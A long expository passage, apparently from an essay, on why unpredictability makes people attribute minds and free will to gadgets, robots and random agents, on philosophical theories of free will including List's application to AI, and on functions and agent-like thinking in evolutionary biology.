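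The phrase "a mind of its own" doesn't explain everything. Students asked about beliefs and desires also gave troublesome computers higher ratings, and the participants who rated gadgets were told to be literal. Another difference in the scanner study is that participants had memorised which gadgets were unpredictable before rating them. Separate results for each item would help, because a rise in ratings of emotion would be much harder to explain as a figure of speech than a rise in ratings of "a mind of its own".

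The descriptions of the gadgets have a similar ambiguity. The predictable Clocky did what its owner had programmed it to do, while the unpredictable one did something its owner hadn't chosen. So the two versions differed in control as well as predictability, and the researchers checked their descriptions with a question about control. Control and predictability are different, since a commuter can predict when the train will leave without controlling it, and someone who presses shuffle on a music player controls when the next song starts without being able to predict which it will be.

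To separate unpredictability from lack of control, a researcher could add a Clocky that always runs away, whatever its owner wants. If people saw as much mind in that clock as in the unpredictable one, they would be responding to their lack of control. In Barrett and Johnson's experiment, too, the groups differed in how much control they had. The museum study comes closer to isolating unpredictability, since visitors could not control Asimo in any condition, but its evidence for an effect is mixed.

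The two clocks also differ in whether the owner decides what they do. If the owner doesn't decide whether a clock runs away or jumps, a reader may naturally suppose that the clock does. The description doesn't mention a random number generator or a faulty switch. If it did, participants would find the clock no easier to predict but might see less mind in it.

### Why a surprise might suggest a mind

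In *On seeing human* (2007), Epley, Waytz and the neuroscientist John Cacioppo proposed a theory in which effectance motivation is one of three influences on how much people anthropomorphise. Another is how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind and how well it seems to fit, which helps to explain why people anthropomorphise things more when they look or move like humans. The third is the desire for company. Waytz and colleagues cite experiments in which people who had been made to feel lonely described their pets as more humanlike.

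On this theory, surprise is neither necessary nor sufficient for anthropomorphism. Heider and Simmel's triangles moved enough like people to suggest motives, and a lonely owner may see a mind in a predictable cat. But Waytz and colleagues say that if an object doesn't bring humans to mind at all, someone who wants to understand it will look for another kind of explanation. They mention research in which people who had lost a sense of control saw patterns in random information or put more trust in God.

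This makes the theory plausible but hard to test. If people see more mind in an unpredictable object, effectance motivation can explain it. If they don't, a defender can say that the object didn't remind them of humans, or that they satisfied the motive in another way. To avoid this, researchers would have to establish beforehand which objects remind people of humans, and then predict which of these objects people will anthropomorphise when the objects become unpredictable.

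A second explanation is evolutionary. The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie argued in *Faces in the Clouds* (1993) that seeing humanlike agents everywhere is a good bet, because mistaking a boulder for a bear does little harm, while mistaking a bear for a boulder can be fatal. The psychologist Justin Barrett proposed that people have a mental mechanism for detecting agents, and that it is oversensitive for this reason.

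The bet can be made exact. Suppose that a noise in the grass comes from a predator with probability p, that ignoring a predator costs L, and that running from nothing costs c. Running is the better choice when pL is greater than (1 − p)c, which is the same as

p > c / (c + L)

If ignoring a predator does 999 times as much harm as running needlessly, running is the better choice whenever the chance of a predator is above one in 1,000. Nearly all of these runs could be false alarms.

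This argument shows that it can be sensible to *act* as if an agent were present, but not that people should believe one is. Someone who leaves the building whenever the fire alarm sounds may be confident each time that there is no fire. The argument also concerns something unseen that might be alive and dangerous. The participants who rated gadgets sat at a computer, knew what they were judging, and answered questions about consciousness and free will. They had no reason to hurry or to fear a mistake.

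The scanner results are weak evidence against this explanation, since the area that responds to living movement was no more active for the unpredictable gadgets. But the participants saw nothing move, so a mechanism for detecting predators might have had nothing to react to. The marbles in Barrett and Johnson's experiment did move, and the results fit either explanation. An object that moves without anyone's control might trigger a mechanism for detecting agents, or it might frustrate someone who wants to control it.

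A third possibility is that people assume intention by default and need a reason to give it up. In *It's No Accident*, Evelyn Rosset (2008) asked adults whether sentences described deliberate or accidental actions. Those who had to answer quickly judged more of the actions to be deliberate, which suggests that seeing them as accidents took extra thought. Her sentences were about people, but the idea extends to gadgets. Participants who read that Clocky follows its owner's program can explain its behaviour without assuming intention, while those who read only that it might run away or jump have no such explanation. Unpredictability would then lead people to see intention by removing the alternative explanation, even if they had no motive to restore a sense of control.

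The experiment with R1 counts against the simplest form of this explanation. Participants with money at stake saw more mind in the robot than the others did. They presumably thought harder about the robot, so they should have seen less mind in it if thought corrects a first impression of intention. But they could have thought harder about what the robot would do next without ever questioning whether it had a mind.

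Blame is a fourth explanation. In experiments published in 2009, Carey Morewedge, a co-author of the 2010 paper, found that people were more likely to think an intentional agent had caused an event if it was bad or unexpected. This could account for the surveys about computers, because a crash is both bad and unexpected. It might also account for some of the effect with gadgets, since participants liked the unpredictable ones less. Blame explains the other experiments less well, because visitors liked the three versions of Asimo about equally, and R1 behaved the same way whether or not people were paid to predict it.

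Good events can also make people suspicious when they lack an explanation. *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs*, by Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch, describes how people who receive an unreasonably generous offer with no explanation imagine "phantom costs", such as a hidden risk or an ulterior motive. Earlier experiments with Nao, a small humanoid robot, found a similar but weaker effect. An offer of free money isn't a harm that needs somebody to blame, so the missing explanation seems to matter more here than the outcome. But the suspicion may depend on the agent making an offer, which, unlike a clock running away, already invites people to ask what the agent wants in return.

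These four explanations are compatible. A person might curse a computer because it has just lost an hour's work, because she can think of no other explanation, and because she wants to know whether it will happen again. The case for effectance motivation as a separate cause depends heavily on the experiment with R1. That experiment is the one that most needs repeating, with more people and with a group that makes predictions without being paid.

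### Feeling able to predict

If people anthropomorphise things to make sense of them, doing so should make them feel that they understand those things. In the last study, 42 people watched videos of a puppy, a robot called Kismet, the alarm clock Clocky and some moving shapes like Heider and Simmel's, and wrote a short essay about each. They were told to anthropomorphise two of the four and to be objective about the other two, as a behaviourist would be. They then rated from 0 to 10 how well they understood each one and how well they could predict its future behaviour.

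The puppy, robot, clock and set of shapes were not equally easy to understand, so the researchers converted the ratings to standard scores, with 0 as the average for each. Participants scored 0.13 on average for the things they had anthropomorphised and −0.13 for those they had described objectively. The difference was only just statistically significant, and small compared with the variation between individuals.

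Either instruction could have produced this difference. Writing about a puppy's wishes may have made people feel that they understood it better, or writing about it without mentioning its wishes, which is unfamiliar and rather frustrating, may have made them feel that they understood it worse. There is no way to tell which, because no group was free to write whatever it liked.

More importantly, the participants reported only how well they felt able to predict. Dennett's case for the intentional stance requires predictions that come true, and a false explanation can be just as satisfying as a correct one. The researchers could have stopped each video early and checked whether the people who had anthropomorphised predicted what came next more accurately. They had collected predictions of this kind for R1, paying a dollar for each correct one, but did not report whether the people who saw more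 mind in the robot made more correct predictions.

Whether attributing a mind to something helps people predict it probably depends on the object. A person who thinks a puppy wants to play will predict its behaviour fairly well, and someone who thinks the large triangle is chasing the disc will often be right about where it goes next. Supposing that the half-and-half Asimo had beliefs would not have helped anyone predict its answers. A visitor who assumed that it knew the answers and wanted to be truthful would have been right about half the time, no better than chance. Visitors saw the least mind in the mostly-no robot, but they could have predicted its answers correctly eight times in ten just by expecting it to say no.

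## Randomness, unpredictability and free will

Waytz and his co-authors asked about free will among other questions about a machine's mind, while Ebert and Wegner (2011), in *Mistaking Randomness for Free Will*, asked only about freedom. They suspected that people mistake randomness in behaviour, their own or someone else's, for free choice.

### Pressing keys to order

In the first experiment, a P or a Q appeared on a screen 100 times, and participants pressed the matching key each time. The letters alternated for one group, while the computer picked each letter at random for the other. Everyone then rated four statements from 1 to 5, for example about whether they had felt free to choose which keys to press. Ebert and Wegner recruited 249 people and analysed the answers of 214, leaving out those who were slow, inaccurate or inconsistent.

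Perceived choice averaged 3.81 in the random group and 3.41 in the alternating group, though both groups were only following on-screen instructions. The effect was modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation in the ratings.

People responded more slowly to random letters, so the task might have felt different because it was harder. To check, the researchers showed half of each group a phrase such as "I'll press P" before each letter. This removed the difference in speed, but people in the random group still felt freer (3.72 against 3.26). Participants' beliefs about free will had no significant effect.

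One of the four statements was that each keypress was the unavoidable product of earlier events. When letters alternate, each one follows from the one before, so people who agreed may only have been describing the letters. The two statements about choosing freely and having no choice avoid this problem. The random group scored higher on these too, both with and without the preview, but neither difference was statistically significant on its own.

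Participants could have disobeyed the screen, so they weren't wrong to report some choice. But they could have disobeyed just as easily in either group, so this doesn't explain the difference between the groups.

### Wandering aliens and repetitive aliens

In the second experiment, 299 people recruited online were asked to imagine that coloured triangles were aliens. Each alien went through seven rounds of nine actions: three moves forward, two left turns, two right turns and two rests. One kind of alien repeated the same round seven times, while the other shuffled the actions each time. These nine actions can be ordered in 7,560 ways, so for a viewer who knew only the list of actions, each of the random alien's rounds had almost 13 bits of entropy, while the repetitive alien's rounds had none after the first.

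The random aliens scored 3.36 for free choice and the repetitive ones 2.76. In a third experiment, 103 participants learned that aliens could travel only on white ground, and a white path showed in advance every place the alien would visit. The random aliens still seemed freer, by 3.26 to 2.67. Ebert and Wegner argue that the terrain shaped both kinds equally, so the random ones were no freer. However, the path didn't fix when an alien would turn or the order in which it would visit each place, and viewers may have thought the alien chose these things.

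Participants also rated the aliens on other qualities:

| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | No marked path: random / repetitive | Marked path: random / repetitive |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 3.36 / 2.76 | 3.26 / 2.67 |
| Thoughtful about its behaviour | 3.21 / 2.70 | 3.36 / 2.45 |
| Intentional | 3.26 / 3.04 | 3.30 / 2.89 |
| Purposeful | 2.81 / 3.01 | 3.26 / 3.36 |

In both experiments, the differences were statistically significant for free choice and thoughtfulness but not for intention or purpose, so people can see an agent as freer without seeing more purpose in what it does.

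This separation is clearer for purpose than for intention. In both experiments, the random aliens scored slightly lower for purpose but higher for intention. The difference in intention had a p-value of about 0.10 in each experiment, and combining the two results gives a p-value of about 0.02, so randomness may have made the aliens seem a little more intentional.

Ebert and Wegner gave the aliens no visible goal because they wanted both kinds to seem equally intentional, so their results can't show how people judge an agent that reaches a goal by unpredictable routes, like the driver on her way to the airport. A better test of whether unpredictability affects perceived purpose would use an alien that wandered differently each time but always finished at the same patch of food.

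They also say that randomness is neither necessary nor sufficient for an action to look free. At a minimum, the action must make sense in its context. If a man who likes soup and salad about equally orders them in no particular pattern, his choices will look free, but if he sometimes pours the soup on the floor, people are more likely to think something is wrong with him.

The aliens on the marked path could seem freer without seeming more responsible. When people rated whether the alien would be to blame for harming somebody, the random and repetitive kinds scored almost the same, at 3.03 and 3.00, although the random kind had scored higher without the path. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, philosophers typically define free will as the control that people need over their actions to deserve praise or blame. Randomness may make an agent seem free without making it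 seem to have that kind of control.

### Does unpredictability make an act free?

Someone who infers freedom from unpredictability has to make two assumptions. The first is that if nobody can predict an act, earlier events didn't determine it. The second is that an act is free if earlier events didn't determine it.

The first assumption is false, because a chaotic system such as the double pendulum is unpredictable even though it is determined. The same is true of a person if the brain is deterministic but too complicated for anyone to predict.

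The luck objection challenges the second assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* gives a version in which someone decides to steal, although until that moment she might have decided not to. There could be another world with the same history up to the decision, in which she doesn't steal. Nothing about her beforehand accounts for the difference, since her character, her reasoning and her wish for money were the same in both worlds. The difference is therefore a matter of luck, and she isn't responsible for it. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, gives the simpler example of people who toss a coin when they can't make up their minds and let it determine the outcome.

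The reverse claim, that a free act must be unpredictable, is also doubtful. List dislikes alcohol and always orders a non-alcoholic drink in restaurants. His friends can predict this, but the choice is still his. Lloyd would spend a long time studying the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe, feeling that he might order anything, but he always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife knew he would.

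Many people seem to accept that a predictable act can be free. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a study in which participants imagined a supercomputer that could predict every human action perfectly. A large majority still said that a person who robbed a bank in that world did so of his own free will. In another study, however, when participants were asked an abstract question that mentioned no particular crime, 86% said that nobody in a deterministic universe could be fully responsible for anything.

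One explanation is that people object to determinism only when they think it means a person's mental states have no effect on what the person does. In a further study, most participants judged agents free when told that earlier events caused the agents' thoughts and those thoughts caused their decisions. Fewer than 20% did so when the description mentioned only events in neurons. But other researchers found that many participants never accept the deterministic description, so it is hard to know whether they are judging a deterministic universe.

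### Kane's undetermined choices

Libertarians about free will believe that people have free will and that determinism would rule it out. The philosopher Robert Kane spent decades trying to defend this view against the luck objection without appealing to anything outside the natural world.

In *Free Will*, Kane accepts that chance by itself doesn't make an act free. He takes one example from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who imagined missing a short putt because of a twitch in his arm. In another example, an assassin aims at a prime minister, twitches and kills an aide. Even if the twitches are undetermined, so that both men could have done otherwise, neither missed freely, because neither meant to miss. For Kane, a person with free will must be able to act in more than one way voluntarily, intentionally and for reasons.

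He thinks that free will also requires some undetermined choices, because people need to be responsible for their own characters. In Kane (2009), *Free Will and the Dialectic of Selfhood*, he considers societies like the one in Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose citizens can do whatever they want because others have conditioned them to want only what they can have. They have a good deal of everyday freedom, but they did not form their own wills. His argument has three steps:

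1. To be ultimately responsible for an act, a person must be at least partly responsible for anything that was sufficient to bring it about, including his character and motives.
2. If earlier acts formed his character, he must also be responsible for whatever was sufficient to bring those about.
3. This would go back for ever unless some of his acts had no sufficient cause.

Kane calls these undetermined acts self-forming actions. They typically happen when people are torn between two choices. Suppose a man finds a wallet and wants to return it, but also wants the money. According to Kane, he tries to make both choices at once, and it is undetermined which effort will succeed. Whichever succeeds, he will have done something he was trying to do, for his own reasons. Kane compares this to a man who hits a glass tabletop to shatter it. Even if it is a matter of chance whether the glass breaks,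 he may well be responsible if it does.

This is a good answer to the claim that chance always removes responsibility. It also fits Ebert and Wegner's condition, because the man with the wallet has reasons for both options and either choice would make sense.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two problems with Kane's account. The first is that it is unclear what it means to try to make a particular choice, and it seems irrational to try to make two incompatible choices at once. The second, more serious problem is that the man who breaks the table does so freely only if his effort to break it was free, so the efforts behind a self-forming action would have to be free too. Kane replies that a person's earlier free choices influenced those efforts, but a child making her first such choice has no earlier ones.

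The philosopher Alfred Mele suggests that responsibility can start small. A young boy who decides not to snatch his sister's toy deserves a little credit, even if there was a chance he would snatch it. He can then become more responsible as his choices shape his later character. This makes luck less troubling, but it doesn't explain how the boy controlled which way his first choice went.

Others reply that the thief's desire for money explains her decision to steal because it raised the probability that she would steal and helped to cause the decision. If she had refrained, they say, her wish to act rightly would have explained that. A critic can answer that she would have had both motives either way, so neither explains why she acted on one rather than the other.

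Even if Kane is right, unpredictability isn't what makes self-forming actions free. An observer might be equally uncertain whether the man will keep the wallet and whether Austin's arm will twitch. But the man's choice is a candidate for free choice because he has reasons for both options and is trying to act on them.

### Luther's stand and the value of privacy

Compatibilists hold that people can have free will even if determinism is true. In *Elbow Room* (1984), Dennett defended this view with the example of Martin Luther, who reportedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when he refused to renounce his criticism of the Church. Dennett accepted that Luther, given his character and convictions, couldn't have recanted, and that anyone who knew him well could have predicted his refusal. Yet Luther was taking full responsibility for the act, and people regard it as free.

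Kane accepts that Luther could have been responsible even if his act was determined, but only if earlier self-forming choices had made him a man who could do nothing else. *Self-Forming Actions, Non-Self-Forming Actions, and Indeterminism* argues that Kane's own naturalistic assumptions imply that all choices are undetermined, which would eliminate his distinction between choices that form a character and choices that follow from it. Unlike Kane and Dennett, List thinks Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which Luther was unwilling to do.

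Dennett (2019) still gives unpredictability a practical role. In a lecture, he distinguished causation from control. Everything a person does may have causes, but she becomes a puppet only if somebody else controls her, and to prevent this she needs to keep her thinking private. He argued that many people have exaggerated this sensible wish for privacy into a wish for absolute unpredictability, which the kind of free will worth wanting doesn't require.

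A poker player has good reason to make her bluffs hard to predict, because opponents who could tell when she was going to bluff could take her money. She could even time her bluffs with a deterministic pseudo-random number generator, as long as nobody else knew the seed. Her bluffs are unpredictable because she has a goal, but an opponent can't infer that goal just from being unable to predict them.

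### Deciders that can't foresee their decisions

Lloyd, a physicist, argues that deciders, even completely deterministic ones, can't in general know what they will decide until they have decided, and that this is why people feel free.

His proof treats a decider as a computer program that answers yes or no to a question. Suppose a forecasting program could always work out any decider's answer at least as fast as the decider could. Someone could then write a decider that uses the forecasting program to predict its own answer and gives the opposite one, which takes almost no extra time. The forecast for that decider would be wrong, so no such forecasting program can exist.

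Forecasting is harder still if deciders have unlimited time. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will finish. Lloyd concludes that no general method can determine whether a decider will reach a decision, let alone what the decision will be. *Free agency and determinism* (2021) notes that treating agents as computer programs is an idealisation.

The proof shows that any method that can predict every decider's decisions must sometimes take longer than the decider does. Lloyd overstates this when he writes that anyone who wants to know a decision must put in at least as much effort as the decider. His wife could predict what he would order for lunch while he was still studying the menu. This is consistent with the proof, because she had to predict only one person, and he wasn't trying to work out her prediction and do something else.

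Lloyd turns his result into a test with four questions, which a decider asks itself:

1. Am I a decider?
2. Do I decide by a kind of reasoning that a computer could in principle simulate?
3. Can I model at least part of my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

A decider that answers yes to the first three questions and no to the last is likely to believe that it has free will. Lloyd counts a thermostat as a decider, but it fails the test because it has only two internal states and can't model anything, including itself. He thinks a computer's operating system could meet the criteria without being conscious, since it can simulate other programs and has to allocate memory to itself as well as to them.

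The test is about whether something believes it is free, not whether it is free. It also relies on honest answers, since a very simple device could print "yes, yes, yes, no" in reply to any four questions. Lloyd says compatibilists can take his results as justifying a central feature of free will, while incompatibilists can take them as explaining an illusion.

Being unable to foresee a result isn't enough to make it a choice. A person multiplying 37 by 46 doesn't know the answer until she has worked it out, but she doesn't choose it. Lloyd may have explained why people's decisions feel open to them beforehand, but he hasn't shown what distinguishes making a decision from doing arithmetic.

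His account also gives other people no way to recognise freedom. A neuroscientist monitoring a woman's brain might learn her decision before she did, even though she could not have predicted it herself. Conversely, observers cannot predict a coin toss, even though the coin makes no decision.

### List's three conditions, and AI

List proposes that a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions. It must be an intentional agent, which acts towards goals based on states such as beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities, meaning more than one course of action it could take. And it must have causal control over its actions, so that its intentional states make the difference to what it does. For example, when List raises his arm to vote yes in a committee, he wouldn't have raised it without the intention to vote yes, and with that intention he would also have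 raised it in similar circumstances. A sleepwalker's movements don't meet these conditions.

Unpredictability is not part of any of the three conditions, and List argues that people should judge AI systems by the same conditions. He uses Dennett's intentional stance as evidence of whether a system meets them, not as a definition. A driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but being able to drive doesn't consist in having one. Similarly, if people can explain a system well only by treating it as an agent that makes choices, that is evidence that it is one.

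List argues that AI systems can have alternative possibilities even if they run on deterministic algorithms, as many do, because what is possible depends on the level of description. If every bit in the computer is specified, only one next action is possible. But many arrangements of bits fit the same description of the system's beliefs and goals, and some may lead to one action and some to another. List holds that free will depends on possibilities at this higher level, which is also the level at which economists explain what people buy.

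List doesn't think a simple chess computer has free will, because a rule that assigns a move to each position explains its play as well as talk of choices does. But if an AI system were so complex that nobody could in practice explain it without treating it as an agent, the case for its free will would resemble the case for ours. He doesn't try to settle whether any existing system qualifies. A system with free will would not have to be conscious, and would bear moral responsibility only if it also had a capacity for moral thought.

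Incompatibilists typically want a stronger ability than List offers, the ability to act otherwise while all the physical facts stay the same. His alternatives appear only when the description leaves some of those facts out. In the same way, someone who knows how a pseudo-random number generator works but not its seed can say the next digit might be a 3 or a 7. List can reply that the generator isn't an agent, and that descriptions of agents leave out physical detail because it doesn't help to explain what they do. This answers people who think only the lowest level of description is real, but it wouldn't satisfy Kane, who wants some choices to have no sufficient cause at any level.

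List's treatment of complexity raises another difficulty. Suppose an AI system seems to have free will because nobody can explain its behaviour in any other way, and an engineer then finds a simple mechanical explanation. It would be strange if the system lost its free will when nothing inside it had changed. List can reply that it never had free will, and that the lack of another explanation was only evidence of free will. But then people's inability to explain a complicated system mechanically is weak evidence that it is free. Stronger evidence would have to come from how well its supposed beliefs and goals predict what it does when circumstances change.

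## Purpose in evolution: functions, and natural selection described as an agent

Biologists have already made a discovery like that engineer's. Until the mid-nineteenth century, most naturalists could explain an eye or a wing only by supposing that somebody had designed it. In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin described natural selection, a mechanical process that could produce them without a designer. Biologists still say what eyes and wings are for, though, and many describe natural selection itself as if it had aims.

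### Unpredictable changes and a recurring fit

Natural selection happens when the members of a population differ, the differences affect how many offspring they leave, and offspring resemble their parents. For example, most rock pocket mice in the deserts of the American Southwest live on pale ground and have pale fur, but some live on old lava flows, where an owl can easily see a pale mouse. Darker mice survive longer there and leave more young, which inherit the dark fur, so dark fur becomes common. No individual mouse changes colour, and neither the mice nor the owls are aiming at a dark population.

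New variants come from mutations, which are changes in DNA. Biologists call mutations random, meaning that a mutation doesn't become more likely because it would be useful. Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück tested this in 1943. They grew many separate cultures of bacteria, each from a few cells, and then exposed them to a virus that kills bacteria. If the virus had caused cells to become resistant, every culture should have contained roughly the same number of resistant cells. Instead, most cultures had few or none, and a few had a great many. Chance mutations that occurred before the virus was added would produce this pattern, because a mutation leaves more resistant descendants the earlier it occurs in a culture's growth.

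Large random changes nearly always do harm, because the parts of an animal are closely adjusted to one another. Sterelny's *Dawkins Vs. Gould* gives the example of a horn on a horse's head, which would be a hindrance without a stronger skull and neck to carry it, even though it might look like a useful weapon. Adaptations therefore usually come from a long series of small changes.

Mice on different lava flows have evolved dark fur through mutations in different genes. A biologist could have predicted that mice on black rock would become dark, but not which mutations would make them so. When a result is predictable but the steps leading to it are not, people are inclined to talk of a goal, as with the driver on her way to the airport. A ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl shows the same pattern, though it has no goal.

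### Dawkins's weasel program

In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins used a small computer program to answer the many people who find it hard to believe that random changes could produce anything complicated. The program's target was a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, which has 28 characters including the spaces. Each character can be any of 26 capital letters or a space, so there are 27²⁸, or about 1.2 × 10⁴⁰, possible strings. A computer that had typed ten million random strings every second since the universe began would have typed fewer than 10²⁵.

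Dawkins's program began with a random string, made many copies of it with occasional errors, and kept the copy most like the target. It then did the same with that copy, and so on. Elsberry notes in *The “Weasel” Saga* that Dawkins reported three runs, which reached the target in 43, 64 and 41 generations.

Dawkins did not say how many copies he used or how often errors occurred, so Elsberry wrote his own version, with 250 copies in each generation. Every character had a 1 in 27 chance of changing to a randomly chosen symbol. His sample run started from WAPXSPETTBEOUNRCUE AEDT BJPH, which has no character in the right place. The run reached 10 correct characters after 10 generations, 20 after 20 and all 28 after 41, by which time the program had tried 10,250 strings.

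The program doesn't protect the characters that are already right, and the average copy is worse than its parent. Elsberry gives the expected change in the number of correct characters from one parent to one copy as

μ(L − C)/K − μC(K − 1)/K

where μ is the error rate, L the length of the string, K the number of symbols and C the number of characters already correct. With 20 correct characters in his version, the result is about −0.7. But about half the copies keep all 20, and roughly one in 190 keeps them all and gains another. A generation of 250 therefore has about a 73% chance of containing an improvement, and is almost certain to contain a copy as good as the parent. Because the program copies only the best string, the losses disappear and the gains accumulate. If the error rate is 1, every copy is a fresh random string, nothing accumulates, and the search becomes hopeless again.

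The weasel program is a misleading model of evolution because its programmer chose a target for it. Dawkins pointed this out himself, writing that "Evolution has no long-term goal". The TalkOrigins Archive's *Claim CF011.1* adds that he meant the program to show how cumulative selection differs from a single random draw, and that applying it to evolution as a whole misreads him.

A related difference is that the program keeps strings that aren't useful yet. WATHSPKT BE US CGEE ALWEBSYX, the best string of Elsberry's eleventh generation, means nothing to a reader and survives only because 13 of its characters match a sentence that doesn't yet exist in the population. Animals aren't selected for resembling their future descendants. If a half-formed eye spreads through a population by selection, it must already help its owners, for example by letting them locate a shadow.

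Natural selection therefore can't take a detour as the airport driver did, because it can't favour a harmful change for its possible later benefits. One result is the route of a nerve in the giraffe. In the giraffe's fishlike ancestors, the nerve ran from the brain to the gills by a short route behind an artery. As the neck lengthened, the nerve stayed hooked round the artery, because each small extension did little harm, while a new route would have required a large change all at once. The nerve now runs several metres, down the neck to the chest and back up, to reach a voice box that is close to the brain.

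### What the heart is for

Anyone who believed that a creator had made the heart could easily say what it was for. Without a creator, talk of purpose caused some discomfort. *Teleological Notions in Biology*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists among the worries that such talk might imply a special life force, or a future result that causes an earlier event. But physiologists could hardly do without it. According to the Encyclopedia, the ancient physician Galen explained the parts of the body by what they contribute to the activities of the whole, and thought this better than a purely mechanical account.

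In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh suggested the word "teleonomic" for the end-directedness of living things, so that biologists could describe it without accepting Aristotle's final causes. Ernst Mayr later defined a teleonomic process more precisely as one that owes its goal-directedness to a program, such as the instructions in an animal's DNA or nervous system. A bird's migration qualifies, but a stone's fall doesn't, because it results from the laws of physics alone.

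The body makes the heart beat faster when the muscles need more oxygen, so supplying blood is an end that a program controls. Nothing in the body adjusts the heart to keep its thump at a certain loudness. Mayr's definition therefore gives a sensible result for the heart, but it doesn't explain what makes the program one *for* pumping, since the same DNA also builds a heart that thumps.

The philosopher Larry Wright (1973) proposed that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. *Function and Teleology* explains that, on this view, the function of windscreen wipers is to remove water because that is why the manufacturer put them there, and the function of hearts is to pump because pumping explains why animals with hearts exist. *Teleological Explanations and Selective Mechanisms* describes this as a loop between causes and effects. The pumping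 of earlier hearts led to later ones, so the loop doesn't run backward in time.

Wright's definition is too broad. Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist whose rubber hose springs a leak and fills the laboratory with chlorine gas, which knocks him out before he can mend the hose. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and the gas is a result of the leak, but nobody would say that the leak has a function.

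Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoided such cases by making function depend on history. For Neander, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Philosophers call this its selected-effect function. The leak has no such function because it isn't descended from earlier leaks that spread by releasing gas.

Robert Cummins (1975) defined a part's function as its contribution to whichever ability of a larger system an investigator wants to explain, regardless of the part's history. This causal-role account fits the way anatomists often work. In the seventeenth century, for example, William Harvey discovered how the heart contributes to circulation without knowing about natural selection.

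The three accounts lead to different answers in some cases. One is the small muscles around the human ear, which are related to the muscles that turn a cat's ears but do almost nothing in people. Another is the first bacterium with a mutation that lets it break down an antibiotic.

| Account | The heart's sounds | Idle ear muscles | The first resistant bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleonomy | No purpose, because no program regulates them | No purpose, because they no longer reach any end | Unclear, because the new enzyme may not be part of any goal-directed process |
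| Selected effect | No function | No function, if only recent selection counts | No function yet |
| Causal role | No function in circulation, but one in diagnosis | No function, unless they contribute to some other ability | A function immediately |

Without the restriction to recent selection, the selected-effect account would imply that the ear muscles are still for turning the ears. The account also implies, oddly, that the first bacterium's enzyme has no function, although an identical enzyme in a descendant has one after the antibiotic has killed enough competing bacteria. A defender can reply that the first bacterium was merely lucky, because the usefulness of its resistance had not yet helped to explain why any bacterium had it.

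Many philosophers think the causal-role account counts too many things as functions. Doctors use heart sounds to find faulty valves, so the sounds have a function if the system being explained is a clinic. Likewise, the cells of a tumour have the function of making it grow. Cummins could accept both results, because on his account a function is always relative to the ability that someone is explaining.

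The two accounts are compatible if they explain different things. Cummins's functions explain how a system works now, and selected-effect functions explain why its parts are there. The second kind of explanation is closer to what people usually mean by purpose. The psychologist Kelemen (1999) found that children and adults mostly regard an object's function as the activity somebody designed it to perform, which also depends on how the object came to exist.

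### Treating the organism as an agent

We can say what a heart is for without claiming that anything pursues a goal. Biologists go further when they say that a bird is trying to raise as many chicks as it can, or that a plant has a strategy for surviving drought. The philosopher Samir Okasha examines this agential thinking in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). It deliberately takes concepts used to describe rational people, such as goals, interests and strategies, and applies them to the rest of the living world.

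Okasha distinguishes two forms of it. In the usual form, biologists treat an evolved organism as an agent with a goal, such as survival or reproduction, and its traits as ways of achieving that goal (University of Bristol, *Agents and Goals in Evolution* page). In the other, they treat natural selection itself as the agent. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha’s Philosophy*, notes that popular accounts often describe evolution this way, with "mother nature" choosing the best traits and discarding the worst.

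Treating an organism as an agent can produce precise predictions. Some wasps lay their eggs in the pupa of a fly, and the young wasps mate with one another before the females fly away. A mother can control the sex of her offspring, because fertilised eggs become daughters and unfertilised eggs become sons. In 1967 the biologist W. D. Hamilton asked what proportion of sons would give her the most grandchildren.

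If she is the only mother using that pupa, her sons compete only with one another, so she needs just enough of them to fertilise their sisters. If other mothers lay there too, an extra son can father young with their daughters, and sons become more valuable. For n mothers, the best proportion of sons in Hamilton's simplest model is

(n − 1) / 2n

The predicted proportion of sons is a quarter when two mothers share a host, two fifths for five, and nearly a half for a large number. Biologists have since found that lone females of the wasp *Nasonia* lay mostly daughters, and that the proportion of sons rises as more females share a host. An observer who supposes that the wasp wants grandchildren can therefore predict how she will respond to other females. The wasp needs only a way to detect them and adjust her proportion of sons, without any idea of a grandchild.

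Okasha says such reasoning requires what he calls unity of purpose. Biologists can treat something as an agent only if its traits serve a single goal, which is usually the organism's fitness, or reproductive success. Organisms generally meet this condition better than genes or groups do. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that Okasha compares unity of purpose to the unity of a mind, because we can explain what a person does by her beliefs and desires only if they are reasonably coherent.

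But organisms don't meet it perfectly. A gene normally has an even chance of passing to each of a mouse's young. In house mice, a stretch of DNA called the t haplotype passes to about nine in ten of a male carrier's offspring, because it disables sperm that lack it. Mice that inherit two copies usually die before birth or, if they are male, grow up sterile.

Such DNA can spread even if it reduces its carriers' reproduction by a quarter, which an observer who treated the mouse as an agent that wants descendants would not expect. Females pass it on at the normal rate of one half, so the average over both sexes is 0.7 instead of 0.5. While the DNA is rare, nearly every carrier has only one copy, and it spreads as long as carriers leave more than 0.5/0.7, or about 71%, of the usual number of offspring. As more mice inherit two copies, the harm increases and eventually stops the spread.

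Biologists call the t haplotype a selfish genetic element. The name is also an example of agential thinking, but a more successful one, because someone who treats the haplotype as trying to copy itself will expect it to disable rival sperm. The observer mistakenly assumed that everything in the mouse served the mouse's goal.

### Mother Nature

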